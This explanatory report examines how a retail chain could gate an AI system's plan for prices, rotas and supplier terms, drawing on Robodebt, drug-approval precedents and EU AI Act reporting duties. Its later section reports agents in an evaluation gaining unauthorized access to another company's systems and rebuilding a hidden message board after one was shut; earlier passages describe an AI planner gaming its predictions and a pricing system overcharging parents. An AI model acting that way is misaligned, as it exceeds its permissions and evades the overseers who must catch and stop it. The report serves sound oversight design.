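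Errors of that size would ruin the stop rule, because the alarm could come from bad forecasting rather than a misunderstood plan. If the ranges hold 77% of results, the skeptic would reach $20 within five predictions about 11% of the time, even if the plan did exactly what it should. If they hold only 22%, that rises to about 93%. Both figures assume that misses are independent.

The retailer can tell whether the forecaster or the plan is at fault by having the same forecaster predict the same five measures in ten stores that aren't on the plan. If the forecasts fail there too, the forecaster is at fault. If they fail only in the pilot stores, the plan is the more likely cause. The comparison adds almost no expense because the retailer already records these measures in every store. Management could start it months before the pilot and use the misses to widen the forecast ranges until they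 contain nine in ten results. Accurate forecasts in the ten stores would show that the forecaster can predict ordinary store results, but not that it can predict the plan's effects.

### Correct predictions of bad outcomes

A correct prediction can still describe a bad outcome, as Boeken and colleagues point out. If the forecaster expects 60 resignations and 60 people resign, the prediction passes the test. Sometimes the forecast causes the bad outcome, as when managers hear that an employee will probably leave, stop offering her the good shifts, and lose her. Each measure therefore needs a limit on what is acceptable as well as a range for what is likely. Management should set the limit, because a forecast can't determine how many resignations are too many.

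A vague prediction such as "Morale will improve" can't be proved wrong, so it doesn't belong on the list until somebody names a survey question, a date and a number. Wide ranges are harder to deal with, because some are justified. At 17 resignations a month per 1,000 employees, the ten pilot stores would lose about 41 people in six months without the plan, and a fair 90% range would run from roughly 30 to 52. The harm in the earlier example would add ten resignations, for a total of about 51, which is still inside the range, so the prediction would come true more often than not even if the plan were driving people out.

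A planner can also act to make its predictions come true. If the system knows that the week-4 range is 3 to 4 minutes, it can move employees from the stockroom to the tills during the hours when somebody times the queues. Keeping the ranges secret, like the results of the outside employee survey, makes this harder, but then the planner can't object to a silly prediction before it's used to judge the plan. A reasonable compromise is to let the planner write the causal chain and have the separate forecaster choose the exact measures, dates and ranges without telling the planner.

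The largest gap in the list of predictions is that it covers only steps somebody thought of, usually steps toward the benefit. The AI system that raised the price of baby formula in towns with no competitor could predict its sales, margins and customer numbers correctly for a year, and none of those predictions would measure the harm to parents. Management can ask a second team or AI system to list the people who might lose from the plan and write a prediction for each of them. For parents in those towns, the prediction could be that the monthly cost of formula will rise by no more than 1%. The harm to parents would still go unchecked if nobody thought to list them.

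## Complaints, inspections and incident reports as warning signals

Parents know what they pay for baby formula, even if nobody at the retail chain thought to list them among the people affected. If one of them complains, management learns about a harm it never chose to measure. The chain already has a complaints desk, so collecting this evidence adds little expense. But most people who are harmed never complain, so management can easily mistake a low number of complaints for good news.

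### Why harmed people stay quiet

Some people who are harmed don't know it. A shopper sees the price of formula in one store and has no reason to compare it with the price 30 miles away, just as the Philadelphia police couldn't object to a false tip they had never seen. Others notice the harm but blame the wrong cause. An employee who keeps getting late shifts may think her manager dislikes her if nobody has told her that software writes the rota. People who know what went wrong may still decide not to complain because it would take too long or because they might lose their good shifts.

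Suppose the new rotas leave 20 employees without childcare, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chain then has a 64% chance of receiving at least one report, but only a 7.5% chance of receiving three or more. Management may treat a single report as a personal problem but begin to see a pattern in three. If easier and safer reporting raised each employee's chance to 30%, the chance of at least three reports would be about 96%. The chain could raise the reporting rate by telling employees that an AI system plans their hours, printing a phone number on the rota and accepting anonymous reports.

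### From complaints to a signal

The number of complaints is hard to interpret on its own. The pilot stores may receive more complaints of every kind simply because managers there asked for feedback. Drug regulators have a similar problem, since they receive reports of suspected side effects without knowing how many patients had the same reaction and did not report it. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) describes the *proportional reporting ratio*, a measure developed with the UK's database of such reports. It compares the share of a drug's reports that concern one reaction with the same share for other drugs.

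The chain can do this with its own complaints.

| | About pay errors | About anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot stores | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| Other stores | 30 | 5,970 | 6,000 |

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{12/400}{30/6{,}000} = \frac{3\%}{0.5\%} = 6$$

If pay errors made up the same share of complaints in the pilot stores as elsewhere, the chain would expect two such complaints there, but it has 12. Evans and colleagues used three minimum criteria for a signal: three cases, a ratio of actual to expected cases of 2, and a chi-squared statistic of 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. The pay complaints meet all three criteria, with a chi-squared of about 32.

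The ratio removes the effect of a general tendency to complain. If a feedback campaign doubled complaints of every kind in the pilot stores, 24 out of 800 would be about pay, which is still 3%. But unrelated complaints can hide a problem. If the new prices brought in another 800 complaints from customers, pay errors would account for 12 out of 1,200, and the ratio would fall to 2 even though pay was no more accurate. A plan that made everything worse in the same proportion would have a ratio of 1.

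The chain should therefore also compare complaints per employee. The pilot stores have 12 pay complaints among 400 employees, and the others have 30 among 7,600, so the pilot stores' rate is 7.6 times as high. A feedback campaign would inflate this figure, but many complaints about prices wouldn't affect it.

Neither comparison gives the true rate of pay errors. The number of people affected would be 12 if everyone with a wrong payslip complained and 120 if only one in ten did, and some of the 12 may have misread a correct payslip. The ratio also doesn't show that the plan caused the errors, or even that there are more of them, because a poster telling employees in the pilot to check their payslips could produce the same figures.

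A 2023 review, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, criticizes many published drug studies for ignoring these limits and presenting such ratios as risks or as proof of cause. It recommends using the ratios as a first screen, after which a clinician reads the individual reports. For the chain, reading the complaints is quick and probably more informative than any further statistics. If all 12 mention shifts that run past midnight, the payroll team can start by checking those shifts.

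Most signals won't reveal anything new. When Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 recently launched drugs, they found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects and 13% were probably due to the patients' illness. The remaining 17%, or about 82, needed further evaluation. An organization that adopts the method has to give somebody time to sort the signals.

### Checking cases at random

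An inspector can find an error that nobody has noticed. Suppose inspectors draw 150 payslips at random from the pilot stores and recalculate each one from the clocking-in records. If 2% of all payslips are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 0.95.$$

Checking 150 payslips at ten minutes each takes 25 hours. It also lets inspectors estimate how common the fault is, which they can't do from complaints. If nine of the payslips are wrong, the estimate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 11%.

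The same sample has only a 14% chance of including a fault that affects one payslip in 1,000. Complaints may be better at finding such rare faults if the damage is large. An employee who receives no pay will almost certainly tell someone, while hundreds of employees may never notice that they are each $3 short. Using both methods covers common faults and serious ones, though a fault that is both rare and minor could escape both.

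The calculation assumes that the payslips are drawn at random from all ten stores, so the 95% figure doesn't apply if a store manager picks them. If the inspectors visit only two stores and the fault occurs in just one, they will miss that store 80% of the time. The chance of finding a fault that affects 2% of payslips also drops to 91% if inspectors recognize only four in five of the errors they see.

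An inspector needs a correct answer to compare with. They can check a payslip against clocking-in records, but they have no such record of how tired a rota should leave people.

### Interviews and outside audits

*Structured interviews* can reveal harm that leaves no record. An interviewer from outside the chain asks randomly chosen employees the same questions, starting with an open one such as "What has changed for you in the past two months?" and then specific ones about childcare or unpaid work after closing. If the plan has harmed one employee in ten in a way they would mention, 30 interviews have a 96% chance of reaching at least one of them. This chance falls quickly if employees are afraid to talk.

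The interviewer should also visit stores that aren't on the plan, because every store has some tired employees, and call people who have resigned, because they may have been harmed the most. Interviews are a poor way to find small financial losses, because few people remember paying an extra dollar.

An *outside audit* can examine the plan's own rules. Inspectors who recalculate 150 payslips using the chain's overtime formula will find no errors if the software applied the formula correctly, even if the formula breaks the law. An auditor who can see the formula, the legal advice and the AI system's instructions could find that kind of fault. But auditors usually get those documents from the organization they are auditing, and this was one way the checks on Australia's Robodebt scheme failed.

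### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated scheme the Australian government used to recover money it believed it had overpaid to people on welfare. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry, examined how the scheme came about and why it lasted. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the Commission's overview, explains how the scheme calculated the debts.

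By law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total an employer had paid, often for a whole year. The scheme divided that total evenly among the fortnights. If the average was too high for the benefit the person had received in a fortnight, the system treated the benefit as overpaid and raised a debt.

Take a student who earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then has no income for 13 fortnights and correctly reports zero while on benefits. Averaging gives

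$$\frac{\$26{,}000}{26} = \$1{,}000$$

for every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden $13,000. (The figures are invented.) People could prevent this by proving what they had earned in each fortnight, up to five years earlier. If they didn't answer the letter, the system used the average. It could also use the average if they confirmed that the annual total was right, and nobody warned them of that.

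Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the largest and most suspicious discrepancies a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 discrepancies with as little staff time as possible. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters.

The government judged the scheme mainly by the money it would save. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) puts the budgeted savings at $4.77 billion up to 2021–22. Human Services also reported that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called this a 20% error rate, but the true rate could have been much higher, because the 80% included every debt based on an average, whether or not the person owed it.

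The department had already produced a far better measure. In 2014 its analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. An inspector who checked a single case at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding a fault.

Robodebt was even rolled out in stages. In 2015 the department tried the process on about 2,600 people, and roughly 60% of them didn't respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it. The Commission couldn't establish whether she heard the results in some other way. In 2016, after a limited release to about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. The pilot's low response rate should have warned officials that letters weren't reaching people or didn't make sense to them, but the full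 scheme treated a failure to respond as grounds for a debt. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those the scheme had been applied to.

The warnings, as the Commission's overview and the Attorney-General's Department describe them, began before the pilot and continued for five years.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, advise that averaging may be inconsistent with it | Officials remove the references to averaging from the proposal that goes to Cabinet |
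| Early 2016 | A compliance officer tells her superiors that the process can't investigate discrepancies properly | The department launches the online version |
| December 2016 | Newspapers fill with stories of wrong debts, and the national council of welfare organizations writes to the minister | The minister improves the process but keeps averaging |
| March 2017 | A tribunal decides that averaging can't prove a debt | The department doesn't appeal, and goes on averaging other people's income |
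| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice says averaging isn't permissible | Nobody finalizes the advice or acts on it |
| September 2019 | The government's Solicitor-General advises that averaged income alone can't establish a debt | Eight weeks later, the government announces that it will stop relying on it |

A former official at the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates government agencies, told the Commission that a dramatic jump in complaints had triggered the Ombudsman's 2017 robodebt investigation, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). But Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, then sent it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported technical problems but accepted that the system raised accurate debts based on the available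 information. Ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was legal.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one official had acted corruptly by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It found that another had intentionally misled Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that four others referred to the Commission had not acted corruptly. The Ombudsman's audit was therefore worse than no audit, at least for a time, because the government could use it to answer every later complaint.

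Successful complaints didn't work as a warning either. When someone won at the tribunal, the department corrected that person's debt but otherwise ignored the reasoning. These first-level decisions weren't published, so the next person couldn't cite them. When a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case. If an organization settles each complaint separately, the people with the strongest evidence stop complaining and the fault remains. Complaining also became riskier in 2017, when the government's media campaign singled out people who had complained.

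The scheme lasted about four years and seven months, from the start of its pilot in April 2015 to November 2019, according to dates from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Almost three of those years came after the surge of complaints. Australia's prime minister said the scheme had raised $1.76 billion in alleged debts against about 526,000 people, according to the Department of Social Services transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The government refunded $746 million to some 381,000 people. The scheme also failed by its own measure, because it cost $971 million and saved an estimated $406 million. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence to the Commission, which was confident that there had been other such deaths.

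Front-line staff, lawyers, charities and tribunal members had all identified the fault, so more data wouldn't have helped much. The people who received their warnings could soften them, leave them in draft or deal with one case at a time. Nobody who received a warning had to either stop the scheme or explain in writing why it should continue.

Several of the Commission's 57 recommendations would create obligations of this kind. Social Services would have three months to finalize draft legal advice or record its reasons for not doing so. Department heads would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations. The Commission also asked the government to consider setting up a body that could audit automated decisions, and to make the rules behind them available to independent experts. These are sensible responses, but they still depend on officials obeying them under political pressure.

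### Reporting duties for AI

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into law. As adopted in 2024, Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyze performance data while the system is in use. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must also investigate the incident and take corrective action.

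The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council approved a delay that June, as datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* reports. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, stand-alone systems must comply from December 2, 2027, and AI built into regulated products as a safety component from August 2, 2028. Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before those dates.

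Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment as one of the high-risk fields for stand-alone systems. An AI system that assigns shifts might therefore be covered, while one that sets grocery prices probably wouldn't be. A type of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date can also get a grace period. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the EU's AI Office will receive serious-incident reports directly and will be the only supervisor of systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them.

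These duties are much stronger than a complaints desk because they set a deadline and require action. But they apply only once the provider learns of the harm, and the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms. Higher grocery bills for 50,000 customers wouldn't qualify, nor would employee fatigue unless someone was badly hurt as a result.

Public incident databases have no such threshold. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect cases mostly from news reports. Planners can use them to find out what has gone wrong elsewhere, which can help them decide what to ask in interviews. They can't use them to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many systems are in use or what share of failures reaches the news. Participants in NIST's review of AI monitoring also found the databases poorly suited to harm that is thinly spread.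 Nobody is obliged to act on an entry.

### When a detected fault doesn't stop the work

*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) makes a similar criticism of AI monitoring in general. Its example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, gained unauthorized access to systems run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Weeks before the breach, OpenAI's security responders noticed that agents were using a shared software service as a message board, and advised that the evaluation could continue. When heavy use later disrupted the service, OpenAI took it offline, fixed the vulnerability it had identified and resumed the evaluations. The people leading that response didn't know about the message board. The agents set up another message board, where they could use discoveries made in other tasks.

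Singh says that researchers, security staff and infrastructure operators each had part of the evidence, and each group treated its part as a different kind of problem. Repairing the service then became enough of a reason to continue. He wants a safety team to assess every group's findings before work restarts and to have the authority to refuse. He also wants the company to record the evidence for any decision to go ahead. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop an evaluation and who can authorize it to resume.

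Better detection might still have helped. OpenAI now monitors what its models write as they reason, which it wasn't doing during these evaluations. According to Singh, the company later tested this monitor and found it would have raised an alarm over a day before the breach. But OpenAI already understood the incident when it ran that test, and the alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it within the day, whereas the responders who saw the first message board had weeks.

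METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident from outside. It received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, far better access than the Ombudsman had to Robodebt's legal advice. But the agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI had investigated the breach and whether its planned remedies would work. METR also acknowledges that concern about whether developers would invite future investigations influenced how it drafted and redacted its report, although it stands by its main conclusions. An auditor's access is safer if it comes from a law, or from a contract that the company can't cancel over an unwelcome report.

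Before the pilot starts, the retail chain can arrange for complaints, inspection results and interview notes to go to one person who doesn't report to the plan's sponsor, and give that person the authority to stop the plan from expanding beyond 10 stores. If the 12 pay complaints turn out to concern shifts past midnight, that person should hold off expansion until the payroll team has checked every late shift in the pilot, not just corrected the 12 payslips. Any executive who wants to expand sooner should have to sign a written explanation.

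## Setting stage sizes, waiting times and stop rules

Management should fix the size of the pilot stage, its length and the rules for ending it before anyone works the first new shift, so that the person with authority to stop the plan knows when to do so. After a few months, the ten pilot stores will probably have produced some complaints, a slightly worse survey and a few resignations that could be due to chance. If management decides only then what counts as enough evidence, the plan's supporters can always answer that nobody has proved any harm.

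### Capping the loss

A website can spend its error budget one failed request at a time because software counts every failure. The retail chain can't count most of the harm its plan might do, so it has to limit the harm that could happen. If a stage exposes $N$ people, and the worst credible loss to each is $\ell$, management sets a *loss cap* $L$ in advance and allows the stage only if

$$N \times \ell \le L.$$

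Suppose a customer could plausibly pay $10 a month more under the new prices, and the stage lasts a year. The 50,000 customers of the ten stores could then lose $6 million in total. If the cap is $600,000, management can either start with one store or keep all ten and have software reject any price list that adds more than $1 a month to the cost of any customer's usual purchases. The price limit is the better choice because management would learn very little from a single store.

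The cap limits the damage even if nobody ever detects any. Its weak point is that someone has to decide which figure is "credible". The plan's sponsor has a reason to pick a low one, so somebody else should pick it, preferably from limits that software enforces. The year must include the time needed to restore the old prices, and $N$ must include everyone the plan can reach, even if they shop elsewhere. Money is the wrong unit for a serious injury, so the chain should also forbid the riskiest actions, such as scheduling someone to close late and open early the next morning.

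Sometimes a stage large enough to give a statistically useful result would exceed the cap. To rule out a severe injury rate of one in 1,000, the chain would need about 75 stores with no cases, far more than it should expose to that risk. It then has to make the plan less dangerous, find another kind of evidence, or accept that it won't know whether the injury rate is that high.

### Waiting until the harm would show

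A release calendar that doubles the number of stores every two weeks reflects how fast the chain can install the plan. The waiting time should be based on how long the harm takes to appear plus how long reports take to arrive. On the earlier curve for resignations, three-quarters of the harm appears within a year. Injury claims may arrive three months late, so the wait for injuries is 15 months.

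If the chain treats its prices, rotas and supplier terms as one plan, it can't expand any of them until the slowest harm has had time to appear. Splitting the plan would let the safer parts expand sooner, but the chain could then miss harm that arises only when the parts are combined. Nobody knows how long harm from a new kind of plan takes to appear, so a cautious estimate would use the longest delay recorded for a similar harm.

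### Drugs approved on early evidence

The closest precedent is *accelerated approval*, which the US Food and Drug Administration introduced in 1992 for drugs against serious diseases. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* lets the agency approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The agency can require the company to run a later trial to confirm that benefit, and it can withdraw the approval if the trial fails to confirm it.

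*FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the FDA approved Zepzelca in June 2020 because it shrank tumors. The confirmatory trial enrolled 724 people, and in June 2026 the company announced that the drug hadn't extended their lives. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy, though Zepzelca caused fewer serious side effects. The FDA withdrew the approval for this use on September 30, 2026, more than six years after granting it.

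AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports a Harvard team's study of 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for a particular use of a cancer drug. After at least five years of follow-up, only 43% had shown a clinical benefit, which The ASCO Post's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Demonstrated Benefit Within 5 Years* defines as longer survival or better quality of life. Yet the FDA converted 63% to regular approval. Another 22% had left the market, and 15% still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years.

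Of the 46, 20 showed a benefit and 29 became regular approvals, so at least nine became regular without evidence that patients lived longer or better. In the team's larger sample, the most common basis for conversion was the time before the cancer grew again, another surrogate. The retail chain would make the same mistake if it approved its rotas based on missed shifts and then treated a staff survey as confirmation, without counting resignations.

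Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined all 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn, and 34 were unresolved. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8. Among the converted drugs, those whose trials were already running at accelerated approval took 2.8 years, and the others took 5.6. Companies may start trials earlier for their more promising drugs, so an early start might not explain the whole difference.

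Delay was a bad sign. Converted drugs that extended survival took a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 for the rest. A late result should therefore make a regulator more suspicious, but accelerated approval lets the company keep selling the drug while the regulator waits.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA must now specify the conditions of a required trial by the date of approval, and these may include enrollment targets and a completion date. It may also require the trial to be underway before approval. Companies must report their progress at least every 180 days, and the U.S. Code requires the FDA to publish what they report. The reform also set out steps for withdrawing a drug, which the law had left mostly undefined. The FDA first used these steps on the cancer drug Pepaxto, according to the law firm Troutman (2024).

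It's too early to tell how much the reform has helped. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found that 24 confirming studies were overdue in January 2026, seven by more than a year. The follow-up studies the FDA orders for other drugs have similar problems. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 and ordered a safety study of 300 patients to examine side effects including liver damage. By the fall of 2025, the study had enrolled 21 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused.

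### Letting approval expire

An accelerated approval stays in force until someone withdraws it. Before the FDA can withdraw one against the company's wishes, it must explain its reasons, offer a meeting and a written appeal, and collect and answer public comments. The FDA may also have to consult an advisory committee if the company asks. These steps protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they leave a drug on sale while its benefit is in doubt.

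The retail chain can make stopping the default. Its approval covers ten stores for 12 months and then lapses unless the person with stopping authority renews it in writing, citing the evidence that management asked for at the start. Renewal at the same size requires good results so far, and expansion also requires the waiting times to be over. If the interviews never happened or the data are unclear, the plan doesn't spread. This gives the sponsor, who wants it to spread, a reason to get the measurements done on time.

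Lonkar proposes a similar default for agents that modify themselves, which is to keep the old version when the evidence is inconclusive. The log should still distinguish an inconclusive result from a failure, because an inconclusive plan may deserve another test. Lonkar allows extra data collection only if the original design provided for it or the statistical method allows for repeated looks at the data. Otherwise a sponsor could keep extending the stage until it had a good month. The agent also must not change itself during the canary.

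Expiry can also do harm, because employees who have rearranged childcare around the new rotas may suffer if the old ones return overnight. Lonkar wants organizations to test their rollback procedure in advance, and the chain could do so in one store, with a month's notice to the staff. Renewal could also become a routine signature. Requiring results for each feared harm makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

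FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) advises against considering accelerated approval if a proper confirming trial would be infeasible. Likewise, if the chain has no practical way to measure an outcome later, a promising early measure shouldn't be enough to approve the plan.

### The full gate for the retail chain

The table applies these rules to six feared harms. The ten pilot stores are in randomly chosen towns, and the caps cover one year. All the figures are invented.

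| Feared harm | Early measure | Comparison | Reporting channel | Wait before expanding | Loss cap | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prices at the till | Refund rate | Towns not on the plan | Complaints desk | 2 weeks | 50,000 customers × $5 = $250,000 | Refunds reach twice the other towns' rate: restore the old prices |
| Higher grocery bills | Cost of past purchases at the new prices | Cost at the old prices | Phone number on receipts | 3 months | 50,000 customers × $12 = $600,000 | Any customer's usual purchases cost over $1 a month more: reject the price list |
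| Unworkable hours | Missed shifts; requests to leave the new rota | Towns not on the plan | Anonymous reports; outside interviews | 12 months | 400 employees × $500 = $200,000 | One employee in ten leaves the new rota: end it |
| Crashes after late shifts | Crashes within two hours of a late shift | The chain's past rate | Injury claims; interviews | 15 months | No money figure; no early opening after a late closing | One crash: suspend late shifts and investigate |
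| Suppliers in financial trouble | Late deliveries; requests for early payment | Randomly chosen suppliers on the old terms | Calls from an outside firm | 12 months, one contract | 20 suppliers × $10,000 = $200,000 | A supplier loses over $10,000: restore its old terms |
| Rivals raising prices too | Cost of a basket at rival stores | Towns not on the plan | Consumer groups | 24 months | None the chain can enforce | Rivals' basket rises 1% more than elsewhere: hide rivals' prices from the agent |

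The $500 limit for employees is credible only if they can return to the old rota on short notice. Their requests to return also provide evidence, because asking to switch back is easier than resigning. Some employees will still be afraid to ask, so the interviews remain necessary.

Stopping after one crash carries only about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year. This assumes the chain normally has one such crash a year across 200 stores, which works out to 0.05 for the ten pilot stores. The chain would also run the test of the plan's own predictions, which can stop the plan before any of the harms appears.

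For the rotas, the full gate improves each of the five factors behind the detection probability.

| What has to go right | Before | Full gate | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain measures the harm | 0.80 | 0.90 | It also counts missed shifts and requests to leave the rota |
| The harm arrives in time | 0.30 | 0.75 | The stage lasts a year instead of about three months |
| There are enough cases | 0.60 | 0.80 | It combines several measures and compares stores with their own past |
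| The chain can attribute them to the plan | 0.80 | 0.90 | It chose the towns at random |
| Nobody has corrupted the measure | 0.85 | 0.95 | An outside firm collects part of the data |
| **All five** | **0.10** | **0.46** | |

Out of 1,000 plans, 200 of them harmful, this gate would pass 108 of the harmful ones. If the extra checks double the false-alarm rate to 10%, it would pass 720 of the 800 harmless ones. The chance of harm after a pass is then

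$$\frac{108}{108 + 720} \approx 13\%,$$

down from 19% with the original gate. If interviews and complaints also caught 30% of the harmful plans that the measurements missed, it would fall to just under 10%.

A pass this weak justifies only modest growth. One cautious rule is to keep the same product of the chance of harm and the number of people exposed at every stage. Under this rule, if a pass lowers the chance of harm from 20% to 13%, the chain can go from 10 stores to about 15. With a detection probability of 0.9 and the original false-alarm rate, it could go to nearly 80. With the original gate, it would stay at 10.

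Some harm would go undetected even if everyone followed the table. The pilot would probably still miss a one-in-1,000 injury, and it might not show how a national competitor would respond to 200 stores. Health damage could take more than two years to appear, and an employee's children may suffer from the new hours without being on the chain's list of people affected. A pass should not change the estimate for a harm that nobody listed, measured or reported.

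### What waiting costs

While the chain waits, people go without any benefit the plan would bring. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates both sides of this trade-off for accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020 among people on Medicare, the US insurance program for older adults. Early access gave patients about 76,000 extra years of life, but 68% of that gain came from just three approvals. About 17% of the patients received drugs for uses that later lost approval, and Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion. The FDA calls unconfirmed drugs "an expected tradeoff" of getting promising ones to patients sooner. That's reasonable for an agency that approves many drugs, because a few great successes can make up for the failures, but the chain has only one plan and no other successes to offset its failure.

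A small *value-of-information* calculation can show whether the wait is worthwhile. Suppose a harmless plan is worth $9.5 million a year in the other 190 stores, as before, and a harmful one causes a net loss of $25 million a year to everyone affected. The plan would run for five years, or four if the chain waits a year first, and the chain drops it after an alarm. With a 20% chance of harm, the expected results in millions of dollars are:

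| | Launch everywhere now | Wait a year, detection 0.10 | Wait a year, detection 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from harmless plans | 38.0 | 28.9 | 27.4 |
| Loss from harmful plans | 25.0 | 18.0 | 10.8 |
| Net | 13.0 | 10.9 | 16.6 |

Waiting with the full gate is worth $3.6 million more than launching at once. Waiting with the weak gate is worse than not waiting, because the delay costs more than the chain saves by stopping the few harmful plans the gate catches. With the full gate, waiting is the best choice if a harmful plan would lose between about $19 million and $63 million a year. The chain should launch now if the loss would be below that range and drop the plan if it would be above it. With the weak gate, the range shrinks to about $33 million to $40 million.

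The answer also changes if the current rotas are harming employees. If a harmless plan would spare them another $9.5 million of harm a year, launching now is worth $51 million, while waiting with the full gate is worth only $44 million. The chain should therefore run the same interviews and injury counts on its current rotas before the pilot, so that it doesn't hold the new plan to a standard the current rotas might fail.

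In the sums, a dollar gained by the chain offsets a dollar lost by a customer or an employee. After a pass with the full gate, the sums come out in favor of launching in all 190 remaining stores, while the cautious rule allows five more. The disagreement is mostly about whether the chain may risk losses that fall on other people. Compensating those people would reduce the disagreement, but only for harm that somebody finds.

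### When quick measures are enough

Most changes don't need a gate like this. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, which would be impossible if each had to wait 12 months. Specialists at their workshop thought an early measurement of the outcome itself was often among the best predictors of the later result. They also preferred simple measures to elaborate ones, because managers need to know why a number changed.

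An ordinary canary is enough when every serious harm appears quickly and is easy to attribute and reverse. If the chain's AI system proposes a new shelf layout, for example, customers who can't find the milk will say so the same day, and staff can put the shelves back overnight. Lonkar recommends sorting changes by risk before evaluating them, so that a good early result doesn't lead to a lighter review. But the workshop listed new products and radical changes as exceptions, where early readings may predict poorly, and a plan that rewrites prices, rotas and supplier terms together is a radical change.

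### Limiting actions instead of measuring outcomes

A more fundamental objection is that outcomes are the wrong thing to judge. If a gate misses half of the harmful plans after a year of work, the chain might do better to restrict what the AI system can do and have people review its reasons. A ban on early openings after late closings starts preventing crashes on the first night. It doesn't need a control group or a large sample, and good quarterly results can't outweigh it.

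Lonkar combines both approaches. No score can override the mandatory checks, and Lonkar wants each check to have an owner and a defined response to failure. Lonkar wouldn't rely on an AI classifier alone to enforce a rule whose violation would be unacceptable.

Reviewing the reasoning can catch harm that the rules allow. If the AI system records that it is raising the price of baby formula because the store has no competitor nearby, a reviewer can object before any parent pays more. This is a strong case, and limits on actions should come first for severe harms that somebody can foresee. The loss cap also depends on these limits, because the $1 limit on price increases makes its worst-case figure credible.

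But rules cover only the harms somebody foresaw, and many permitted actions can add up to a harmful result. At the German gas stations, each price change was an ordinary business decision, yet drivers ended up paying more. A system's written reasons may also omit what led to its choice, and even complete and sincere reasoning can be wrong about the world. The doctors who prescribed drugs to suppress premature heartbeats had a sensible argument and hid nothing, so a reviewer would probably have approved their reasoning. Researchers discovered the mistake only when they counted the deaths in a trial.
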